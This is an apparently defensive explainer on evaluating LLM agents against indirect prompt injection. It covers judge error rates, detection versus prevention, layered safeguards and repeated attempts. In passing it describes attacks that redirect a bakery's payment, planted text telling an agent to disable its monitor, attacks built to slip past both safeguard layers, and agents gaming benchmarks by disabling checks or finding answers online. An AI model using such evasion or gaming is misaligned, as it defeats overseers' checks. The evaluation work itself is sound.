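An agent with a command line can do the same thing in many ways, so a search for one specific call may miss the harm. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) gave each attack a unique trace, such as a marker file or a specific network connection, and had the harness check for it after the run. They ignored the alarms of the defence they were testing, because otherwise an attack that the defence missed would have counted as a failed attack.

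A language-model judge is useful when the harm is hard to define in code. A program can check whether an email contains an exact copy of a private message, but not whether it reveals the same secret in different words. However, the judge may wrongly decide that an agent obeyed a planted instruction when it only quoted it, or accept an agent's claim to have made a payment that the bank rejected. The planted instruction might also hijack the judge, so *AgentArmor* includes a warning in its judge's prompt.

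Long transcripts are also hard to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 200 runs of coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with people on specific questions, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed all its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

Human reviewers can disagree as well. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people independently labelled the same 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe and agreed on only 80.0% of them. Two careful people could easily disagree about the cancelled payment, so the tester should write down how to count such cases before anyone starts labelling.

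### Degrees of success

Once the bakery's agent has read the planted instruction, there are at least five possible outcomes:

- **Recognised:** the agent tells the owner about the suspicious instruction and doesn't follow it.
- **Ignored:** the agent pays Harrow Mill and never mentions the instruction.
- **Tried and failed:** the agent attempts the transfer, but the bank rejects it.
- **Partly succeeded:** the agent sends the attacker £500 instead of £2,000.
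- **Succeeded:** the attacker receives the full £2,000.

A strict yes-or-no check can't distinguish an agent that warned the owner from one that lost £500 of her money.

*AgentArmor* uses a language model to give each attack one of four grades: complete failure, only some steps completed, steps completed with wrong details, or full success. A typing error would fall under wrong details. The lowest grade covers both attacks the agent recognised and attacks it ignored, which is reasonable for measuring harm but doesn't show whether the user would have learned of the attack.

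A simpler option is to publish two rates. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used a strict count of cases where the agent completed the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed count that also included attempts with wrong or missing details. A large gap between the two suggests that the agent often tries to obey the attacker but makes mistakes.

Even an attack success rate of zero may have little to do with resisting attacks. In the same study, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the logs showed that the agent often put off payments when it thought details were missing. The testers therefore told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. A bakery owner might well prefer an agent that asks before paying. But the developer should know that the zero rate depends on this habit, because a later version that works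 more independently could stop asking.

### Why incompetence isn't safety

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured attempts separately from successes. It used 864 attack cases to test agents that operate a desktop computer and websites. A program decided whether each attack had succeeded, and a language-model judge decided whether the agent had tried to carry it out. When the agents started on the page containing the attack, success rates reached 66.2% and attempt rates reached 92.5%. Every agent attempted more attacks than it completed, often because it wasn't capable enough to finish.

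If every success begins with an attempt, then

attack success rate = a × c,

where a is the share of runs in which the agent attempts the harmful task and c is the share of those attempts that it completes. Suppose an agent attempts 60% of attacks and completes 30% of its attempts, giving a success rate of 18%. The next version attempts only 50% but completes 90%, so its success rate rises to 45%. The developer has made the agent slightly more resistant and much more dangerous.

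The original 18% is still a fair estimate of how often attacks would succeed against the first version, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about the next model. A low attempt rate would be better evidence of resistance.

More capable models aren't necessarily easier to attack. When Liao and colleagues later ran agents from the start of each task, attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 but 50% of the time against the stronger Opus 4.6, which had better defences. Both rates are alarmingly high, given that the agents had to reach the attack on their own.

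### How judge errors change the rate

Attempts are usually harder to define in code than payments, so measuring them often requires a judge. Two numbers describe the judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it also marks as successes. If α is the true attack success rate and the harness makes one attempt per scenario, Chouldechova and colleagues show that

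expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The measured rate therefore combines the real successes that the judge catches with the failed attacks that it gets wrong. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply the following error rates:

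| System | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The judge misses more successful attacks on A and counts more failed attacks on B as successes, so A looks much safer than B. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate on both systems would not reveal the problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, but rarely made this error with other models. The type of attack can also affect judges' accuracy. Attacks that add strings of nonsense may make a model produce confused answers, which some judges wrongly count as successes.

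A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the measured rate is 5%, the FPR is 3% and the TPR is 90%. Then the true success rate is α = (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%, less than half the measured rate. In 1,000 runs, about 23 attacks would succeed, and the judge would correctly flag about 21 of them. It would also flag about 29 of the 977 failed attacks, so most of the 50 reported successes would be false positives.

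False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed, because almost every run is then a failed attack that the judge could mislabel as a success. A judge that mislabels 3% of failed attacks would report a 3% success rate against an agent that no attack ever beat. Repeated attempts make this worse, because if the errors were independent, 15 attempts per scenario would lead the judge to report at least one success in 1 − 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 37% of scenarios.

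The corrected rate is sensitive to errors in the estimated FPR. If the tester found three false positives among 100 failed attacks labelled by hand, finding one more would have lowered the corrected rate to about 1.2%, and finding one fewer would have raised it to about 3.4%. When the measured rate is below the estimated FPR, the corrected rate is negative. This may be due to chance, or the judge may make fewer errors on these runs than on the labelled ones.

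### Testing the judge

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes how to validate a judge. The tester applies the judge to the runs, samples some from every category it assigned, and has people label them without seeing its verdicts. The sample should include runs that weren't flagged, because otherwise the tester wouldn't find successful attacks that the judge missed. The tester then compares the two sets of labels to calculate the judge's error rates. If some categories are overrepresented in the sample, the calculation has to weight them back to their real proportions.

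The tester should do this separately for each system and type of attack, and again after changing the judge model. If real successes are too rare to estimate the TPR, the tester can run more attacks or use artificial examples. A scripted agent that always pays the thief would provide plenty of successes, though its transcripts may be easier to judge than real ones.

Dubois and colleagues' own example shows why validation is necessary. To find refusals in the transcripts of agents attempting hacking challenges, they first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed many refusals because models phrased them differently. They then used a language-model judge with four categories, which was 99.0% accurate on 400 samples. When they reviewed the results, they also found agents that had given up and claimed the task was impossible, so they rewrote the definition of an indirect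 refusal.

Testing a revised judge on the examples that prompted the revision can make it look better than it is. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) avoided this by finalizing its judges before testing them on a separate set of runs.

Refusals are relatively easy to recognise, but judges do less well with broader questions of safety. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, GPT-5.4 agreed with individual human labels 78.1% of the time, and with 85.2% of the labels on the 128 runs where both human labellers agreed. In *DailySafe* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety labels on 89.7% of 300 conversations, which didn't involve agents using tools. The testers also inspected each disagreement, which may have raised the agreement rate if the judge's verdicts influenced them.

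Judges can also miss harm. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recorded far fewer safety events than human raters did. Both models are old, but a judge's mistakes may still make an agent look safer than it is.

Few studies report how well a judge agrees with human labels for each system separately. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) does, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for a Qwen model. Reporting the two separately is good practice, though with only 25 cases per model, the difference could easily be noise.

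An agreement rate of 85% or 90% is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 5%, a judge that labels every attack a failure will agree with 95% of correct human labels but miss every successful attack. The tester therefore needs the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).

At low failure rates, the best remedy is often to have people read every run the judge flags. In the earlier example, they would read 50 of the 1,000 transcripts and could remove the 29 false positives. About two successful attacks would remain among the 950 unflagged runs, and a random sample of 100 of those runs would probably contain neither. A more sensitive judge would catch more of them, but people would have to read more transcripts.

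### Reaching the goal by the wrong route

Even an accurate state check can measure the wrong thing. In late 2025, CAISI searched its test records for agents that had passed without solving the intended problem. Those tests measured ability rather than resistance to attack, but an attack harness can have the same flaw.

The CVE-Bench benchmark tests whether an agent can exploit a specific software flaw by checking for an effect such as a crashed server. GPT-4o crashed one server by flooding it with random data, without using the flaw. Several other models also found unintended solutions on the 15 tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found answers on the internet in three cases and o3 in one. On a test of software repairs, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes such as disabling a check in the code. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model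 tried to guess an answer on at least one Cybench task, but none of the guesses worked.

Suppose the program in the bakery scenario checks only whether the balance has fallen below £11,560, the amount left after paying the invoice. An agent that pays Harrow Mill twice by mistake would trigger the check without following the attacker. A check can also miss harm done in a way the tester didn't expect. If the developer of the email assistant inspects only outgoing mail, an assistant that copies a private message into a calendar invitation for the attacker will pass. Running the scenario without an attack can reveal false alarms, but the tester is more likely to find missed harm by reading transcripts.

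CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used three language models as reviewers. It gave each one the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful case it reported. CAISI warns that the reviewers may have missed other cases.

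The reviewers improved considerably once they had the intended solution. CAISI found it useful to start with overly sensitive reviewers and then reduce the false positives. It has since taken its coding tests offline, restricted internet access in its hacking tests and rewritten unclear rules. It also recommends marking a run as failed if the agent breaks the rules, even when the final state looks right.

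Reading transcripts is worthwhile even when nobody suspects cheating, because average pass rates can hide how agents behave and why they fail. For this reason, UK AISI analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its tests, many times more than a small team could read closely. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading both passes and failures, as well as runs that hit a limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. They also report that *AgentHarm*'s error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the agent that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only after the benchmark's release.

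## Measuring detection and prevention separately

The success check can show that the thief received £2,000, but not whether anything warned the bakery owner. A monitor might flag the transfer ten minutes after the bank has sent it, detecting the attack without preventing the harm. In another run, the agent might ignore the planted instruction and pay only Harrow Mill, without triggering an alarm. The owner's money is safe, but she doesn't learn that somebody is tampering with her invoices.

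Testers of ordinary security software had the same problem. If a product blocks the first step of an intrusion, testers can't see whether it would have detected the later steps, so a single run is a poor test of both detection and prevention. MITRE, an American non-profit that replays the methods of known hacking groups against commercial products, at first scored only detection, and vendors had to switch off blocking so that the simulated intrusion could run to its end. MITRE later added separate protection tests with blocking on.

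### A table of outcomes

For every attack run, the harness should record whether the harm occurred, whether an alarm sounded, and when. An alarm is in time if it sounds before the harmful action takes effect.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | A: the warning didn't help | B: the safeguard stopped the attack, or it would have failed anyway |
| Alarm too late | C: somebody can still respond | Impossible, since there is no harm to be late for |
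| No alarm | D: undetected harm | E: the attack failed quietly |

Runs land in cell A when the safeguard only warns and nobody acts, or when the agent reaches the same result by another route. With N attack runs in total:

- detection rate = (A + B + C) / N
- prevention rate = (B + E) / N
- undetected harm rate = D / N

The detection rate includes late alarms, which have some value because the owner may still be able to recall the payment or change a stolen password. Undetected harm is worse, since nobody knows to fix it. The false alarm rate can't be calculated from this table because it has to be measured on runs without an attack.

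### How much harm did the safeguard remove?

Suppose a developer tests a new safeguard on 1,000 attack runs and gets these results:

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | 0 | 875 | 875 |
| Alarm too late | 25 | – | 25 |
| No alarm | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 90%, the prevention rate is 96% and the undetected harm rate is 1.5%. The prevention rate, which a developer might well advertise, includes attacks that would have failed without the safeguard. When the developer runs the same attacks with the safeguard off, only 300 end in harm. The model ignores the other 700 or fails to carry them out, so a safeguard that did nothing would have scored 70% for prevention.

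The fairer measure is the share of harm that the safeguard removed:

share removed = (harm rate off − harm rate on) / harm rate off = (0.30 − 0.04) / 0.30 ≈ 87%.

The 90% detection rate also makes the defense look better than it is. Alarms sounded in only 25 of the 40 runs that ended in harm (62.5%), and all 25 came too late. Many of the other 875 alarms must have been for attacks that the model would have ignored. Those alarms still alert the owner to the attacks, but they didn't save her any money.

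To measure a safeguard's effect, testers need to run the same scenarios and attacks with and without it, keeping the model and settings the same. Because the agent may act differently each time, they can tell how far the rate of successful attacks fell, but not in which individual runs the safeguard made the difference. Testers should also let an adaptive attacker practise against the safeguard.

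Adding a filter can sometimes raise the attack success rate. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested filters based on LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content, against malicious tool descriptions. The filters lowered the rate somewhat for GPT-4o but raised it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because their added instructions interfered with Gemini's tendency to refuse. Both models are old, but testers can only detect this kind of effect if they also run the agent without the filter.

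Data from real use rarely comes from matched sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in which users approved actions by hand with sessions in auto mode, where a classifier decides. Among sessions flagged by the company's safety pipeline, 6.3% of the manual ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it doesn't measure how much, because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

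### Auto mode in the browser

Anthropic's July 2026 browser test does have matched results. Attackers made ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios, against models with no safeguards and against the same models in auto mode, which there combines the probes and the classifier. These are the results with thinking on:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
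|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The Opus 4.8 result is better evidence for auto mode than the perfect score on Sonnet 5, where only about a dozen attempts succeeded without auto mode. With Opus 4.8, auto mode cut successful attempts from about 400 to one, a 99.7% reduction.

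Customers who turn on auto mode should expect a smaller improvement than this, because Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs the probes for customers, but Anthropic switched them off for the test to measure the bare model. In Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4.8, the probes alone cut the attack success rate by 70% in coding (from 7.03% to 2.09%) and by 28% on the desktop (from 7.14% to 5.11%). The browser results also don't include alarm counts, so the detection rate and the number of late alarms are unknown.

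A second test, which Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, shows how a perfect prevention rate can involve very little credit. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but without safeguards the average success rate was already only 0.09%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer on. The Codex reviewer had a worse final rate but removed 69% of a much larger number of successes. (The attackers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.)

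### Argus and the agent's own refusals

Argus, the defence that Kashyap and colleagues built, monitors an agent from inside the operating system. It uses the user's request to determine which files the agent may change and which servers it may contact. If the agent attempts any other operation that could do damage, Argus pauses it for a check and kills the process responsible if the operation fails. The agent keeps running and can try another way to finish the task.

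The team's main measure, the defence success rate, is the same as the prevention rate. An attack that Argus detects too late still counts as successful, and one that the agent never tries to carry out counts as defended. The table also shows the proportion by which Argus reduced successful attacks, calculated from the published rates. Each scenario was run five times and counted as broken if the attack succeeded in any run.

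| Model | Attacks succeeding without Argus | Attacks succeeding with Argus | Defence success rate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 72.1% | 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 63.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100% |

Most of Opus 4.7's perfect score comes from the model itself, as Argus added only the last 8.1 points. Argus stopped a smaller share of the attacks that succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 than of those that succeeded against GPT-5.1. Its results look better with Sonnet 4.6 because far more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 before Argus was added.

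The detection rate can also be lower than the prevention rate. In one group of attacks, the planted text told the agent to find Argus and shut it down. With GLM-5.2, Argus detected 9 of 15 attempts (60%), but none of the 15 disabled it, because the agent didn't have permission to interfere with its process. Reporting only the detection rate would have made this protection look weaker than it was.

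### Alarms on the attacks that work

A safeguard that monitors an agent's actions has nothing to detect when the model ignores an attack. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gives the agent fake tools that no legitimate task would need, plants fake passwords, and checks payments and emails against a list of approved recipients. An agent that follows a planted instruction will often trigger an alarm by using a fake tool or password, or by paying or emailing someone who isn't on the list.

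AgentShield raised an alarm in 35.6% of 512 attack runs on GPT-4o-mini and 36.5% on GPT-5-mini. Rassul and Rashid argue that the detection rate should count only attacks that the agent obeyed. By that measure, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 attacks (90.7%) on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. This measure is reasonable for a monitor of actions, but not for a probe that reads incoming text, because such a probe could in principle flag every attack whether or not the model obeys.

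These counts don't match the paper's stated attack success rates, however. If 129 of 512 attacks succeeded, the rate was 25%, but the paper gives 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini. It gives 0.0% for GPT-5-mini, which would leave no successful attacks to detect. The larger counts may include runs in which the agent started to follow the instruction but didn't reach the attacker's goal. It is therefore safer to read the 90.7% and 100% as detection rates for runs in which the agent obeyed to some degree, rather than for completed harm.

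The traps worked fairly well. Agents called the fake tools 87 times even after an attack had warned them that the tools were traps. Some of the few attacks that got through on open models did so because the model had put spaces in a bank account number, which broke the comparison with the approved list. A more basic weakness is that an attacker can have the agent email an approved contact without triggering anything.

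### Which layer stopped the attack?

When an attack fails, the developer wants to know whether the model refused it or something outside the model blocked it. To find out, *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) recorded all the traffic between scaffold and model. In each attack, another agent sent the target a task that involved installing a program the attacker controlled. Han ran each combination of three attack versions, three scaffolds and five models 20 times, for 900 attacks in total.

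| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started, then stopped of its own accord | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the scaffold blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The scaffolds' 9.1% is much smaller than the models' share, but the scaffolds could only block attacks that the models let through. They stopped 82 of those 325 attacks, or 25%. The rate for any later layer should likewise be calculated from only the attacks that reach it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that checks the user's prompt and then the model's answer, and notes that many test prompts never reach the second check. The full set of prompts therefore can't be used to measure how good that check is.

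Attribution can reveal differences that the attack success rate doesn't show. In one version of the attack, Kimi K2.7 Code at least began the harmful task in all 20 runs in the OpenClaw scaffold, but no attack succeeded, while all 20 succeeded with the same model in Claude Code. Someone who saw only the 0% success rate in OpenClaw might wrongly conclude that the model had resisted the attack. After a scaffold refused an action, the model often tried to get the same result with a different tool.

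The layer that makes the final decision may depend on another layer to stop an attack. One of Han's scaffolds, Hermes, labels messages from other agents as coming from an untrusted sender. With one model, every attempt at one version of the attack ended in a refusal, and Han's classification credited all of those refusals to the model. When Han replaced the label with neutral wording, 12 of 20 attacks succeeded. The refusals had depended largely on the label, which could only be shown by comparing results with and without it.

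The harness needs to record enough detail to measure both detection and prevention. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, describes a harness that logs every tool call, its arguments, and the layer that blocked it, if any. Blocked calls stay in the log, so analysts can distinguish an attack that a safeguard stopped from one that the agent never attempted. The harness also does not start if there is no place to insert a planted instruction, because in an older benchmark that Shaw audited, 39 of 43 planted instructions never reached the agent.

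### False alarms and lost usefulness

Like a refusal rate, a prevention rate means little unless the tester also measures how much the defence disrupts harmless work. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers up to April 2026, Chu (2026) criticises most published evaluations for leaving out the false alarm rate. Chu gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, which makes it unusable. Chu recommends that testers report both rates for every defence.

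The false alarm rate depends on which harmless data the tester chooses. Rassul and Rashid tested two existing text classifiers on prompts in several languages. One, from ProtectAI, flagged 2.1% of harmless English prompts but 97.5% of harmless Kurdish ones. It also flagged 97.6% of Kurdish attacks. Despite its high detection rate, the classifier could barely distinguish attacks from harmless prompts in Kurdish, because it flagged nearly all of both.

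Harmless data should also resemble the material in which attacks would hide. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports separate results for realistic responses from business software (0 false alarms in 110) and artificial ones (1 in 404), and treats the realistic set as the better guide to real use. AgentShield had no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, but those were 97 tasks, each run five times on one model. Its list of approved recipients also fitted the benchmark. A real bakery takes on new suppliers, and the first payment to each would cause a false alarm unless somebody had updated the list. Even when no false alarms are observed, the true rate may be above zero, particularly if the sample is small.

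False alarms and lost usefulness are related, but a safeguard can have a lot of one and little of the other. Kashyap and colleagues' results include several examples:

| Safeguard and model | Harmless runs with a false alarm | Tasks completed without the safeguard | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus, GLM-5.2 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Argus, GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| DataSentinel, GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
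| CaMeL, GPT-5.1 | 4.7% | 98.4% | 77.0% |

Argus raised false alarms in more than a quarter of harmless runs with GLM-5.2, yet the agent finished almost as many tasks as without it, because Argus kills one process and lets the agent try again. CaMeL, which restricts the agent's plan before it acts, raised far fewer false alarms but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a fifth. Comparing the two on only one of these measures would give some buyers the wrong ranking. In an older result in *The Price of Safety* (2026), an injection detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless AgentDojo tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

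Measuring lost usefulness requires matched runs with and without the safeguard, just as measuring prevented harm does. The benchmark that Shaw audited reported a high rate of "false rejections" for an agent that had no safeguard to reject anything. The agent was failing because files were missing from the test environment. In Shaw's own tests of GPT-5.6 Terra, only one of 43 attacks succeeded without a safeguard. Adding a second model to review each tool call raised the false rejection rate to 11.5% and did not improve security.

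### The error rates of auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions. The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, 52 real overeager actions | Missed, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
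|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Here it cut false alarms to about a twentieth and roughly tripled the misses. The 17% is the miss rate for overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user allowed without an attacker involved, for example by deleting shared files when asked to tidy up. It does not measure missed prompt injections, and it is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly determined that the user had consented.

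A false alarm rate of 0.4% per tool call adds up over a session. If false alarms were independent, a session with 200 checked calls would have at least one with probability

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Anthropic's system limits the disruption from blocked actions by telling the agent why each action was blocked, so that the agent can look for a safer route. The system escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

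Anthropic's August article reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". It may be, but by the same arithmetic, false alarms alone would produce that 10% if each session had 26 checked calls. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

### When almost every alarm is false

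Attacks are much rarer in ordinary use than in a harness, so a larger share of alarms will be false. Suppose that one in 100,000 tool results contains an attack, and that a probe detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.4% of harmless results. (The 0.4% is a realistic figure taken from auto mode's classifier, which checks actions rather than tool results.) Ten million tool results would contain 100 attacks. The probe would raise 99 real alarms and about 40,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 400 would be real.

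In general, if π is the share of results that contain an attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

In a harness with equal numbers of attacks and harmless results, the same probe would look much better, because 99.6% of its alarms would be real. Improving detection to 100% would hardly help in ordinary use, because it would add only one real alarm to the 40,099. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about one per 100,000 harmless results. Checking that the probe had reached that rate would take several hundred thousand harmless results.

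The harm from 40,000 false alarms depends on what happens after each one. If the agent only receives a warning and carries on carefully, the harm may be small. If a person has to read each alarm, too many needless ones can lower that person's detection rate, because people stop paying attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

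### Do two layers fail independently?

Anthropic writes that auto mode's probes and classifier act on incoming data and outgoing actions "so that the two layers fail independently". If their failures were fully independent, their miss rates would multiply, so two layers that each missed 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

We can expect some independence between the two layers because the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages or files that the agent has read. An attacker can't write text that persuades the classifier directly. An attack can still be hard for both layers to catch. If a planted note in the bakery's files lists a new account number for Harrow Mill in a matter-of-fact tone, it doesn't look much like an injection, and the resulting payment looks like what the owner asked for.

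Differences in difficulty are enough to break the multiplication. Suppose each layer misses 2% of easy attacks and 38% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each layer misses 20% on average, so independence predicts that both miss 4%. Even if the layers fail independently within each kind, the true figure is

(0.02² + 0.38²) / 2 ≈ 7.2%,

which is nearly double. An attacker who used only hard attacks would get past both layers 14% of the time.

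The harness can test independence by recording what each layer decides about the same attack. Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers allows this for a different pair of reviewers, a person and the auto mode classifier, because both judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Subtraction from the published counts gives the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
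| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people and the classifier had failed independently, both would have missed about 910 × 116 / 1,053 ≈ 100 commands, and they actually both missed 110. These figures seem close, but the gap matters more to someone adding a human reviewer to the classifier. People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. They caught six of the classifier's 116 misses, compared with the 16 or so expected if the failures had been independent.

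For two automatic layers, the simplest version of this test has both of them record their decisions without blocking anything, so that the second layer also judges the attacks that the first would have stopped. It doesn't quite work for Anthropic's probes. In Claude Code, a probe that flags a web page adds a warning for the model, and whether the attack fails depends on how the model responds. The tester therefore needs four sets of matched runs: no safeguards, probes only, classifier only, and both. If the layers are independent, the shares of harm that remain should multiply:

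both / none = (probes only / none) × (classifier only / none).

Suppose the harm rate is 30% with no safeguards, 9% with only the probes and 3% with only the classifier. If the two layers fail independently, the rate with both should be 0.3 × 0.1 × 30% = 0.9%. A measured rate of 2% would suggest that the layers tend to miss the same attacks, while a rate well below 0.9% would suggest that each layer is better at stopping the attacks the other misses. Anthropic has published the browser results for no safeguards and for both layers together. Running the same 129 scenarios twice more, once with each layer alone, would provide the two missing rates.

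## Repeated attempts, sample size and uncertainty

Rerunning Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios on an unchanged system would give slightly different results, because an agent may ignore a planted instruction on one run and obey it on the next. Running each scenario once shows only one of the possible outcomes, while an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

### The chance that one of k attempts works

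Suppose that an attack on the bakery's agent succeeds with probability p each time. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

k-attempt success rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts. That chance rises to 63% in 100 attempts and to over 99% in 500.

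The formula holds if p stays the same and no attempt affects the next, which is roughly true when an attacker sends the same email to many fresh copies of one agent. If the attacker learns from each failure, p rises and the formula gives too low a figure. The figure is too high if the bakery owner blocks the sender after the first suspicious email, because later attempts never arrive.

Some researchers count a case as broken only if all k attempts succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this criterion to measure how reliable an attack is. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.5 and k = 10, an attacker succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time and on every attempt only 0.1% of the time. A "success rate at 10" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says whether it requires one success or ten.

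### Why the average is not enough

The formula applies to a single scenario. Using the average rate over all scenarios gives too high an answer whenever the scenarios differ. The table applies the formula to the average rate for several tests described earlier. The Claude and GPT results come from Anthropic's July system card, with thinking on and no added safeguards on the Claude models.

| Test | Attempts (k) | Average single-attempt rate | Formula applied to the average | Measured k-attempt rate |
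|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five malicious tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 57% | almost 100% | 80% |
| Competition attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Competition attacks, Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Automated attacker, coding, Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Automated attacker, computer use, Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

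In the computer-use test, the attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, which gives the published rate of 0.54%. If every scenario had carried the same risk, the attacker would be expected to succeed in about nine of them, but it succeeded in only one. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the published rate doesn't describe any single scenario.

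The coding test had almost the same success rate per attempt, but its successes were spread over a third of the scenarios. A developer who compared only 0.54% with 0.56% would conclude that Opus 5 is equally safe on both surfaces, even though coding gave an attacker with 200 tries far more openings.

Differences between scenarios may explain only part of the clustering. An automated attacker can reuse an attack that worked, so successes would cluster even if all 14 scenarios had been equally risky at the start. The formula doesn't hold in either case, because it assumes that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p.

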